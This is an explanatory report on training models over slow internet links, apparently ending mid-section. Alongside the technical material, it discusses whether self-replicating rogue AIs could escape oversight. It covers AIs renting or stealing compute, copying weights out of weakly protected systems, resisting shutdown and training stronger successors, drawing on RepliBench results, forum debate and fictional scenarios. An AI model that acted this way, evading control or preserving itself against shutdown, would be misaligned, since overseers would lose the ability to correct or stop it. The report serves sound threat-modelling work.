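# Decentralized low-communication training and whether scattered compute could support AI self-improvement

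## Why large models are trained in one place

Decentralized low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model on machines that are far apart and connected only by ordinary internet links. Start-ups and volunteers use it to build open models without a large data centre. It also bears on the AI safety question of whether AI systems running outside human control, on machines scattered around the world, could train a model stronger than themselves. Leading models have so far come from very large clusters of chips with fast dedicated links. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on this remaining so. Developers concentrate their chips because of the arithmetic of training.

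### What a training run consists of

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to make those predictions more accurate.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, breaks a training step into three parts. A forward pass runs text through the model to produce predictions. A backward pass computes a gradient for each parameter, a number that shows how the prediction error would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Each step uses a batch of text because gradients from a few sentences are noisy. For recent models, a batch typically holds 4 to 60 million tokens, and the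 number of steps in a run is the total training tokens divided by the batch size.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The usual estimate is C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in two operations per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four in the backward pass. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, applies the estimate to Meta's Llama 3 70B: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

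A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the "compute-optimal" balance, the one that gives the best model, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute needed. Developers often deliberately train on more text than this, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to use afterwards. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

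No single chip could finish a run of this size in a practical amount of time. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, reported that the main training of its V3 model took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 300 years on one chip. A cluster of 2,048 chips finished it in under two months. Epoch AI compares the first Transformer of 2017 (the design behind today's language models), which needed 8 chips for 12 hours, with Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 16,000 chips for around two months. Developers can't make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, because a run of more than six months or so risks producing a model that is out of date when it appears.

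The training described so far is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training follows, and an important part of it is reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. An update then makes the better attempts more likely. The two stages place different demands on a network because a machine can generate a rollout without communicating with any other, while pretraining consists entirely of gradient steps. All of post-training took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning has become much more prominent since then, so that ratio is a poor guide to newer models.

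### Why replicas exchange gradients at every step

The simplest way to divide a training run among many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and receives its own share of the batch. With 100 replicas and a batch of 60 million tokens, each replica processes 600,000 tokens and computes its own gradients. The replicas then average their gradients over the network, and each uses that average to update its parameters. The result is the same as if one enormous machine had processed the whole batch. Without the averaging, each replica would learn only from its own share of the data, and the replicas would gradually become 100 different models.

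The difficulty is the size of what the replicas exchange. Gradients contain one number per parameter, so the message is as large as the model however little text a replica has processed. Adding chips shortens the computation in each step and leaves the communication as long as before. How To Scale Your Model turns this into a condition. Chips stay busy only if

tokens per chip per step > chip speed (FLOP per second) ÷ link speed (bytes per second).

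For Google's TPU v5p chip on its ordinary cluster links, the right-hand side is about 2,550 tokens, which is easy to satisfy. The same chip on a home connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps) would need roughly 30 million tokens per step. DeepSeek's full batch was about 63 million tokens, enough for only two such chips, so adding a third would not make the run any faster. Enlarging the batch helps little past a certain size, because the gradients are already nearly free of noise.

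Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few specialized parts of the network, make the imbalance between communication and computation worse. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Its training computation depends on the 37 billion (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), but gradients must be exchanged for all 671 billion.

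Large clusters also divide the model itself, because it does not fit on one chip. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results along. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication and must synchronize after every one or two multiplications. DeepSeek's chips had fast links, at 160 gigabytes per second within a machine and 50 gigabytes per second (400 gigabits) between machines, but traffic among experts on different machines still took about as long as the computation. Its engineers had to write a new schedule that ran communication and computation at the same time.

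### The same run over home connections

*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, puts data-centre networks at more than 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) and the links available to decentralized training at under 10 Gbps. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for home connections, less than a six-thousandth of the data-centre figure. It then calculates what would happen if someone trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such links with plain data parallelism.

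- The run has 14.8 trillion training tokens and batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
- Each update involves 671 billion gradients of 32 bits, or 21.5 trillion bits. A node must send that much and receive that much, so the total is about 43 trillion bits.
- At 60 Mbps, 43 trillion bits take about 716,000 seconds, or roughly 8 days.
- At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take some 5,000 years.

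DeepSeek's own cluster needed about 20 seconds per update, going by its reported pace of 3.7 days per trillion tokens.

The assumptions about home connections hardly matter to the conclusion. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*, which relays measurements by the speed-testing firm of that name, gives American medians of 68 Mbps for uploads and 316 Mbps for downloads in early 2026. With those speeds an update takes about four and a half days and the run about 2,800 years. A more serious objection is that a dispersed AI population might rent servers with far better connections than a household has. The same calculation for three kinds of link runs as follows, counting communication alone:

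| Link | One update | 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 Mbps | about 8 days | about 5,000 years |
| Fast internet link, 10 Gbps | about 72 minutes | about 32 years |
| One data-centre link, 400 Gbps | under 2 minutes | about 10 months |

The cluster does better than even the last row because it splits the gradients across many such links in parallel, and because its engineers use fewer than 32 bits for some of the numbers they send.

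The 5,000-year figure assumes the most naive method, which nobody proposes to use for a large model. It also assumes that every node could hold a 671-billion-parameter model, which no home computer can. Still, the example shows that a developer would have to cut traffic about 5,000-fold on home links, or about 32-fold at 10 Gbps, to bring communication time down to one year. Otherwise the model must be smaller. Epoch AI calculates that a 60 Mbps link can synchronize at most 600 million parameters in ten minutes, less than a thousandth of the number in DeepSeek-V3. Methods such as DiLoCo instead reduce traffic by letting replicas train for many steps between exchanges.

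### Distributed and decentralized training

"Training across many sites" can refer to two different activities, which writers on AI policy often confuse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling it distributed training when one organization coordinates a run across several distant pools of compute, and decentralized training when a community supplies the machines and no central body is in charge.

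Companies distribute training across sites because electricity is in short supply. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain at a single location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies of this size can also lease unused optical fibre between their sites, so they do not need to use the public internet.

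The standard example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The start-up Prime Intellect trained it on contributed chips on different continents, connected at typical internet speeds. By the formula above, training it on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a fiftieth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Decentralized training aims to work without a central body, but no training protocol had fully achieved this in 2025.

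A company's success in joining two of its own campuses by private fibre is weak evidence about what rented servers and home computers could do. A dispersed AI population would fall somewhere between these two cases. It would face the same physical conditions as decentralized training, with slow links, mixed hardware and machines that drop out. But it might be organized like a single company if the copies really did work towards one end, and it would then have less need of the elaborate checks that strangers use to verify each other's work. "Scattered compute" here means chips spread over many sites with ordinary internet links between them, whoever owns them.

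### What the question is

The idea of a dispersed population of AI systems comes mostly from scenarios. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional account posted on the AI Alignment Forum, describes "rogue AIs", self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight. They first appear in mid-2026, number about 100,000 by that November and reach about a million in 2027. The figures are invented, but people imagine a similar arrangement, with very many copies of one or a few models, each running on a rented or stolen machine and able to communicate with the rest over the internet.

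Such a population must be able to keep itself running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families, to test for this ability. In 15 of the families, the strongest model in the published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest variants, that was true of 9 families. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up deployments that lasted. UK AISI expected that the full ability could soon emerge, and models have improved a good deal since.

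A perfect score on those tasks would not show whether the copies could improve themselves. Running a copy requires the weights and enough chips to hold them. Each copy works independently, so the population can grow one machine at a time, and slow links between the machines do little harm. Slow links are an obstacle when training one model, because all the machines must act on a shared set of parameters. Training also requires data, a sound recipe and the skill to diagnose failed runs. A million copies can do more work than a thousand, but every one has the same weights and abilities as the first.

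A successor is a model that the population trains, or has others train for it, and that is more capable than the copies already running. It can be trained from scratch or built by training the existing weights further, for instance with reinforcement learning. Better software tools around an unchanged model do not count, and neither does a stronger model that someone else trained independently. In the scenario just described, the rogue population makes its biggest advance through theft rather than training, when a more advanced model leaks from its developer and replaces most of the older copies.

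Even if a population trained a successor better than itself, that successor might not matter, because the companies also keep improving their models. By the time it was trained, a better model might already have been available for the public to rent for a year.

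## Three views on whether a scattered AI population could build a stronger successor

Views fall roughly into three camps. Some people think scattered compute could be enough to train a stronger model. Others think improvement needs concentrated clusters, because a dispersed population would have too little compute to keep up with the companies that own such clusters. A middle group thinks scattered machines could improve existing weights but could not pretrain a frontier model, meaning one as strong as the leading companies' best. Nearly everything written about rogue AIs in particular is argument or fiction. The more technical claims concern start-ups and volunteers, and some come from firms with a commercial interest in decentralized training.

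The argument about rogue AIs goes back largely to one exchange on the AI Alignment Forum. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, posted on 31 May, Segerie (2024) warned of AI systems that could acquire resources, copy themselves between computers and adapt to obstacles. The AI researchers Richard Ngo, Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk were among those who replied.

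### Scattered compute could be enough

Segerie argued that if a chip rents for $1 an hour and an AI can steadily earn more than that, it can pay for itself and then for more copies, so the population grows exponentially. He expected the numbers to level off eventually, but thought selection would continue because copies that were better at surviving and gathering resources would leave more descendants. If AIs could adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, he put the chance of an irreversible and gradual loss of control at 60%. He gave no model for that figure, and he estimated the time left as "6 months or 5 years".

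Natural selection requires variation, and copies with identical weights differ only in their instructions and tools unless something retrains them. Ngo called the natural-selection argument fairly weak. Segerie conceded that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. He thought the open-source community was more likely to drive improvement, because its members keep finding ways to compress models and run them across many machines. A rogue population could adopt these improvements without having developed them. He added that open-source developers were somewhat behind the leading companies on compute but not far behind on technique. If data or technique, rather than compute, limits progress, a shortage of chips gives much less protection than people assume.

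Greenblatt argued more carefully that once AIs can sustain themselves, even a "moderately potent" ability to improve themselves, for instance by training successors, would be enough to make the situation frightening. Evaluators would find it hard to rule that ability out because there are so many possible routes to improvement. He added that rogue AIs would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organization has ever had. Human AI projects depend on employees, which limits how much they can do and makes them easier to trace. But he granted that AI companies would have the same labour, and that a lack of compute would probably be a real problem for the rogue AIs. He worried mainly about a world in which the companies had slowed down.

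Another commenter argued that rogue AIs wouldn't be short of compute. They might have more than the leading companies, especially if the companies obeyed the law while the AIs stole whatever they could. The commenter added that good hackers might take over more than 90% of the internet, but gave no calculation. Most machines on the internet are phones, home computers and office servers without chips suited to training, so controlling 90% of them would give the AIs a far smaller share of the useful compute.

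Wijk made the narrower claim that AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. Large numbers of suitable chips are scattered around the world untracked, and he could rent some with very few identity checks. He said he was not predicting that the AIs could get 5% of the world's AI chips, or as many as a well-funded company, and he expected their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. His argument supports the view that a scattered population could survive, but leaves open whether it could improve.

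Greenblatt and Wijk also discussed whether ordinary data-centre internet connections could link enough machines to run a very large model. Wijk's rough calculation follows.

- The model has 10 trillion parameters, of which a quarter are active for any one token. It is divided among 20 servers, each with eight H100s (a type of Nvidia data-centre chip).
- Each token passes from one server to the next as about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results. A link of 1 gigabyte per second can carry some 30,000 tokens a second, which Wijk halved to allow for imperfect use.
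- Each server performs about 250 billion operations per token. At 15,000 tokens a second that comes to 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 20 to 25% of what the server can do.

He called the result borderline and said it would probably work, though he had put the numbers together hastily. The calculation covers running a model. Training several replicas of it would also require each server to exchange its share of the parameters with its counterparts in the other replicas. That share is 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which takes more than eight minutes to send. This delay would make training far too slow if it came at every step but would hardly matter once a day, so whether training is practical depends on how rarely the replicas can synchronize.

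Pluralis, a start-up that develops decentralized training, has made the general case that scattered machines can communicate rarely enough to train a model together. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for the company first published in July 2024, Long (2024) argued that there was "no core technical blocker" and that such training was already possible "in certain configurations". He responded to four objections, which he called myths.

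Long pointed out that researchers had trained models of 1.3 billion parameters over slow 200 Mbps connections at about half the normal speed. He expected heavy compression and spare copies of the weights to make the remaining slowdown negligible. He also thought the approach could reach a trillion parameters with enough layers, but admitted it was unclear how well such a deep model would perform. His evidence comes from models several hundred times smaller than that. He is also inconsistent about how slow internet links are. He says they are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre, but the speeds he quotes (200 Mbps and 500 Gbps) differ by a factor of 2,500.

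Long answered the concern about small machines by saying that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 gigabytes, which a consumer graphics card can hold. He also argued that scattered machines save money because they avoid data-centre cooling, which he put at 40% of running costs, and can use cheap electricity in places where nobody would build a data centre. He thought price was secondary anyway, because the best model would win most of the market and earn back its training costs, however high. That reasoning suits a business with customers better than an AI population that has to pay rent every hour.

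The last objection was that nobody could assemble a large enough swarm. Long accepted that volunteers had never assembled one. Folding@home, a project that borrows idle computers for medical research, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in March 2020, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would provide about 350 exaFLOPS. But people contribute far more hardware when they are paid. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times the 240 megawatts that Meta's chips would use. Long concluded that decentralized training could gather more computing power than any single company and so might produce the best models.

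The comparison is in watts because, as Long notes, Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, which is what training consists of. It shows that one payment scheme can attract a huge amount of specialized hardware. But the miners' machines could not train a model, and a swarm for AI would have to compete with the companies for its chips. Clusters are also growing, and if a training run reaches the 5 gigawatts that Kryś and colleagues cite as a projection for 2030, the miners would draw about 3 times as much power as a single run, down from 70 times.

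Long openly stated that his company aims to create a publicly owned competitor to the few firms that dominate AI. In his essay, he leaves the supply of training data and the effect on AI safety for later, and he makes no claim about rogue AIs. Part of his forecast has since been borne out. Clark (2026) reported in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model in a globally distributed run. That model is 55 times the size of Long's example, though it was trained on much better hardware than the "consumer-grade" machines he had in mind. *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, describes decentralized networks as closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. In a 2025 review of the field, Epoch AI described training over the internet as lagging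 far behind the frontier.

### Improvement needs concentrated clusters

Ngo replied to Segerie that he thought the opposite. Rogue AIs would live at the fringes of society, constantly fending off people's attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies, "but with far fewer computational resources". If they grew big enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive law enforcement and anyone else who might ask where the money came from. Ngo accepted that superintelligent systems could do all this, but he doubted that models around or slightly above human level could. He worried more that people would deliberately give millions of such models sensitive work, including AI research.

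Greenblatt's point about labour did not persuade Ngo, who answered that the more labour the rogue AIs had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought crime would be hard to prevent but that stopping the proceeds from buying compute would be relatively easy. Greenblatt disagreed, because the authorities would have to control everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s. Ngo concluded that unless the companies slowed down a great deal, rogue AIs would need to be extremely good at either replicating or improving themselves to overcome what he called a "huge compute penalty". He compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to invent something worse than nuclear weapons. The programme could cause trouble, but it would always be the smaller problem and would fall further behind as the two countries advanced. One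 commenter asked why AIs with good hacking skills would not simply steal the companies' progress.

Ngo's argument is about how much compute each side has, so it would apply just as well if the scattered machines had perfect connections. He also sets a high standard, since a population that fell steadily behind the companies might still train a model better than its own copies. The case for concentrated clusters is strongest when his argument is combined with the losses from slow links, because the two disadvantages multiply. If, for illustration, a population had a hundredth of a company's compute and lost half of that to slow links, as in Long's example, it would have a two-hundredth left, and a run that takes the company three months would take the population 50 years.

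A population that steals its compute may also struggle to keep hold of the right machines. Ordinary malware thrives on neglected home and office computers, but chips that can train large models earn their owners a great deal of money, so an owner is likely to notice quickly when some of them stop earning. This is much less of a problem for a population that rents its compute and pays on time. For that population, Ngo's claim that the authorities could cut off payment matters more.

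Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, published on 30 May 2025 as an alternative to the better-known *AI 2027* scenario, assumes similar limits. In its account of November 2026, the rogue AIs can improve themselves only through fine-tuning (further training of existing weights, usually on a modest amount of data) and better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Earlier in the story, experts calm the public by explaining that even the companies' internal models speed up research only marginally and that the rogue AIs lack the compute for any meaningful advance.

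Ånestrand's rogue AIs also share little common purpose. About 70% work to earn money, often for the people who launched them, and another 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states. Some gather with humans in online communities that work on AI development. A population like this could not pool its machines for one large training run, even if the network links allowed it, because most of its members are pursuing other goals. The people who worry most about scattered training tend to imagine copies that cooperate, which is an additional assumption that the Rogue Replication Timeline does not make.

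The scenario is weak evidence that training a successor is impossible, because its author decided what the rogue AIs could do. He supports it with forecasts of when AIs could replicate and how many there would be, but none of the analyses he lists focuses on training on scattered machines. In a related post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, he compares several similar stories to prepare for his own and says he is not trying to judge which is most plausible. The scenario also lends some support to the opposing view. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a rogue AI that fine-tuned itself into a more capable model would have produced a successor, though perhaps only a slightly better one.

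### Scattered compute could improve existing weights

No one in the debate about rogue AIs clearly argues for the intermediate position. It is reconstructed here from statements about companies and open models.

Its technical basis is the difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that large pretraining runs are hard to decentralize, while reinforcement learning demands less of the network because it needs fewer updates between chips. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of building a model, companies may have more reason to spread their training out. They might then no longer need the large buildings and new fibre-optic cables that make today's multi-site training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, a researcher quoted in the article, cautions that reinforcement learning of this kind is not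 yet well understood.

Applied to a rogue population, the argument starts from the full set of weights that every copy already has, which someone else paid to pretrain. The copies could attempt tasks on their own machines, send the results to a few better-equipped sites, and receive updated weights in return. Slow links would hinder this much less than they hinder pretraining. The population still could not produce a new base model on the companies' scale, so its improvements would have to come from further training of the old one.

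Recent results suggest that AI systems are acquiring the necessary skill. PostTrainBench is a test in which AI agents take an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and try to raise its performance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, traces the scores over about a year:

| System | When reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
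| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 34.1% |
| Locus, using Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 44.7% |

The company Intology says that its research system, Locus, used extra compute to produce a set of models that together outperformed the version of Qwen3-1.7B tuned by its own developers. Intology also says the benchmark's creators verified the results and checked for cheating, but this is a company's account of its own product. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

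Locus, in the last row, uses the same underlying model as the entry above it but scores 10.6 points higher because of better scaffolding. Progress on scaffolding could therefore make Ånestrand's rogue AIs better at training, which connects the two kinds of improvement he allows them.

However, Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model, and the agents that trained it are far more capable, so they can supply good examples and recognize good work. They would lose that advantage when building a successor, because they would have to improve a model as strong as themselves. The benchmark also measures only skill at training, not how well the work could be split across computers connected by slow links.

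Both other camps can object to the compromise. Those who think scattered compute is enough could say that the limit on pretraining hardly matters if most new capability comes from reinforcement learning, because a population could repeat that training on each improved model. Sceptics could answer that further training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, so the gains shrink with each round, and that companies can do the same work with many more chips. Neither objection is decisive until someone measures how far post-training can go.

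### Questions that evidence could settle

The three camps disagree less about values than about quantities, most of which researchers can measure or at least estimate.

- How much can replicas reduce the data they exchange before the finished model suffers? Long's example covers 1.3 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 500 times as many.
- Can machines train a model that none of them could hold alone? Wijk's servers could probably run one between them. Training takes more memory, because the machines must store gradients and the optimizer's running records as well as the weights.
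- How much compute does a run waste as it grows from 20 sites to thousands? The useful measure is centralized-equivalent compute, the amount a single well-run cluster would need to produce an equally good model.
- How many suitable chips could a dispersed population rent or steal, and how long could it keep them? The forum's guesses ranged from more compute than the leading companies have to a supply that the world could mostly cut off.
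- How far can post-training raise a model that is already as capable as its trainer? The most telling result would be a group of AI agents improving a model of their own strength with the work spread over ordinary internet links.
- How much compute do the experiments behind a successor use before the main run begins? If good ideas are the scarce resource, as Segerie feared, a million skilled copies could make up for a lack of chips. If researchers can only discover which ideas work by testing them at large scale, the copies would spend most of their time waiting for machines.
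- How long would the population need, and how good would other people's models be by then? To stay relevant in Ngo's sense, the population would have to go on producing successors as quickly as companies with far more compute.

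## How models can be trained over slow links

Plain data parallelism is too slow to be practical over home connections, but since 2023 researchers have developed methods that exchange far less data. Most of them build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each copy of the model trains by itself for many steps before the copies merge their changes. Later methods shrink the messages, send them while the chips keep computing, or let a run continue when some machines are slow or missing.

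### DiLoCo step by step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapts federated averaging, a technique for training models on mobile phones without collecting the phones' data. One round of DiLoCo has five steps.

1. Each of k replicas starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. The replicas do not communicate during this time.
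3. Replica i subtracts its new weights from the shared starting point to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k. This is the only step that uses the slow links.
5. An outer step updates the shared weights with a rule called Nesterov momentum: m ← βm + Δ, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

The next round starts from the new θ. The momentum, m, is a running total of past averages in which older rounds count for less. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and β to 0.9. With α at 1 and β at 0, there would be no momentum, and the outer step would replace the shared weights with the average of the replicas' weights.

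Momentum amplifies changes that persist over many rounds. Suppose the averaged pseudo-gradient for one parameter is 1 in every round. The momentum builds up to 10, and the parameter moves by 0.7 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 7 per round. If the pseudo-gradient instead alternates between 1 and −1, the momentum ends up alternating between about 0.5 and −0.5, and the parameter only moves back and forth by about 1.

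Douillard and colleagues chose this rule because it worked best. Simple averaging and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, both did poorly as outer steps. They suggested that the reason might be that Nesterov's correction suits pseudo-gradients that each cover hundreds of steps. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect of outer momentum on a model with 512 million parameters. Without it, DiLoCo's final loss (its prediction error) rose from 2.760 to 2.868, which is more than the 0.07 gap between DiLoCo and ordinary synchronous training in the same study.

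### The original experiment

In the main 2023 experiment, the researchers first trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then continued for 64,000 steps each, synchronizing every 500 steps, or 128 times. To make the test harder, the researchers gave each replica a different kind of text. They measured results in perplexity, where lower is better (a model guessing evenly among 15 tokens would score 15).

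| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous training, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than synchronous training with the same compute, while communicating 500 times less often. The synchronous run was not a hard baseline to beat, because it used eight times the compute on an eightfold larger batch, which is rather wasteful. The last row shows that the same compute produces a better model when the steps run one after another. The researchers acknowledged that DiLoCo saves time but uses some extra compute and data, and that adding replicas beyond eight brought little gain.

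The method's performance fell only slightly under harder conditions. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps rather than every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Randomly discarding half of all the pseudo-gradients, as an unreliable network might, raised it by 2.1%. Starting from random weights instead of a partly trained model raised it by about 0.1 points. However, these tests used small models, the largest of which had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of the time.

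### Sending the update in parts

DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not peak traffic. After hundreds of steps without communication, every replica has to send its whole pseudo-gradient at once, and its chips sit idle until the merged update arrives. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to DiLoCo in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

- **Fragments.** They divided the model into fragments of three layers and gave each its own timetable. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the replicas merge one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but each burst is smaller. In a 24-layer model the peak fell eightfold.
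- **Overlap.** Replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.
- **Shorter numbers.** They sent each number in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size. The receiving machines still added the numbers up in 32-bit precision. This did no measurable harm.

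The Streaming DiLoCo paper compares its full method with data parallelism by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. Data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and reached a loss of 2.67, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.10 terabytes and reached 2.66. Synchronizing every hundred steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending numbers in fewer bits reduced it by another factor of 4, for a 400-fold reduction overall. With ten times as many tokens, both methods reached a loss of 2.45.

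The researchers also estimated that over a 1 Gbps link, the shorter run would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. Either would take 0.67 hours if communication took no time. In their simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed links of 1 to 5 Gbps to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps. The required bandwidth barely grows with model size because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send data. A rented server might well have a link this fast, but a home upload connection is at least 15 times too slow.

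Most of these experiments used only two replicas, which is the easiest case, and Douillard and colleagues called increasing that number the most pressing remaining work. DiLoCo also needs more memory than data parallelism. Each node stores five numbers per parameter instead of three, because it also keeps the last shared weights and the momentum. It can hold most of this extra data in ordinary memory rather than on the chip.

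### Compressing the update

The two main forms of compression are quantization, in which a replica sends each number in fewer bits, and sparsification, in which it sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, 4-bit quantization was harmless, but sparsification made the model clearly worse. If a replica discards the small changes in every round, a parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction never gets them.

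Error feedback is the usual remedy. Each replica stores whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes. Suppose a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round and the replica sends only values above 1. If the store keeps 95% of its contents from one round to the next, it grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the replica sends the accumulated change in the fourth round.

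The DeMo optimizer, developed by the start-up Nous Research, uses this idea and has replicas send a small, sparse message at every step. Sarfi and colleagues, some of whom work at the decentralized-training company Covenant AI, combined it with DiLoCo's long gaps between messages. They found that simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo worked badly, even with error feedback. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum altogether. With e for a replica's store of unsent changes, each round runs as follows:

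- e ← βe + Δ, with β = 0.95
- message = the largest values in e, each rounded to 2 bits
- e ← e − message
- θ ← θ − α × (the average of all the replicas' messages)

The first line is almost the same as DiLoCo's momentum formula, so the store can replace momentum. In a test of this, each replica kept its own momentum and removed the largest entries from it after every round, as SparseLoCo does with its store. The loss was 2.761, against 2.760 for normal DiLoCo.

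The table compares the methods on a 512-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized every 15 steps. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of messages.

| Method | Message size | Messages | Total per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
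| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of data parallelism with about 900 times less traffic. Its 17-megabyte message averages 0.27 bits per model parameter. Each value a replica sends takes about 8.6 bits, of which only 2 encode the value itself. Most of the rest identify the parameter it belongs to, so rounding the values more coarsely would save little. The researchers tested the method on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and Epoch AI reports that Covenant AI later used it in a 72-billion-parameter training run.

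Other researchers have changed the optimizers instead. MuLoCo replaces AdamW in the inner steps with Muon, which evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces IsoLoCo, which evens out the merged pseudo-gradient in a similar way. In tests with up to 128 replicas, IsoLoCo ended with a lower loss than DiLoCo, and its lead grew with the number of replicas. With 32 or more replicas, IsoLoCo combined with Muon did best of the low-communication methods tested. These changes don't shrink the messages, but they may let a run use more sites before quality suffers.

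### Averaging without waiting

In a standard DiLoCo run, every replica must take part in the same average. Machines usually compute it by passing data around a ring, so the slowest link limits the speed, and one broken link can force them to restart the calculation. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate average instead. The team works at Pluralis and includes Alexander Long, who wrote the company's 2024 essay on decentralized training.

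Their starting point is gossip averaging, in which replicas pair off at random and each pair averages its values. One round of pairing cuts the squared disagreement among the replicas roughly in half. If an exchange fails, the replicas merely agree a little less. The researchers then split DiLoCo's synchronization into two averages:

- While the inner steps run, the replicas average the weights they had at the end of the previous round. This happens in the background and delays nothing.
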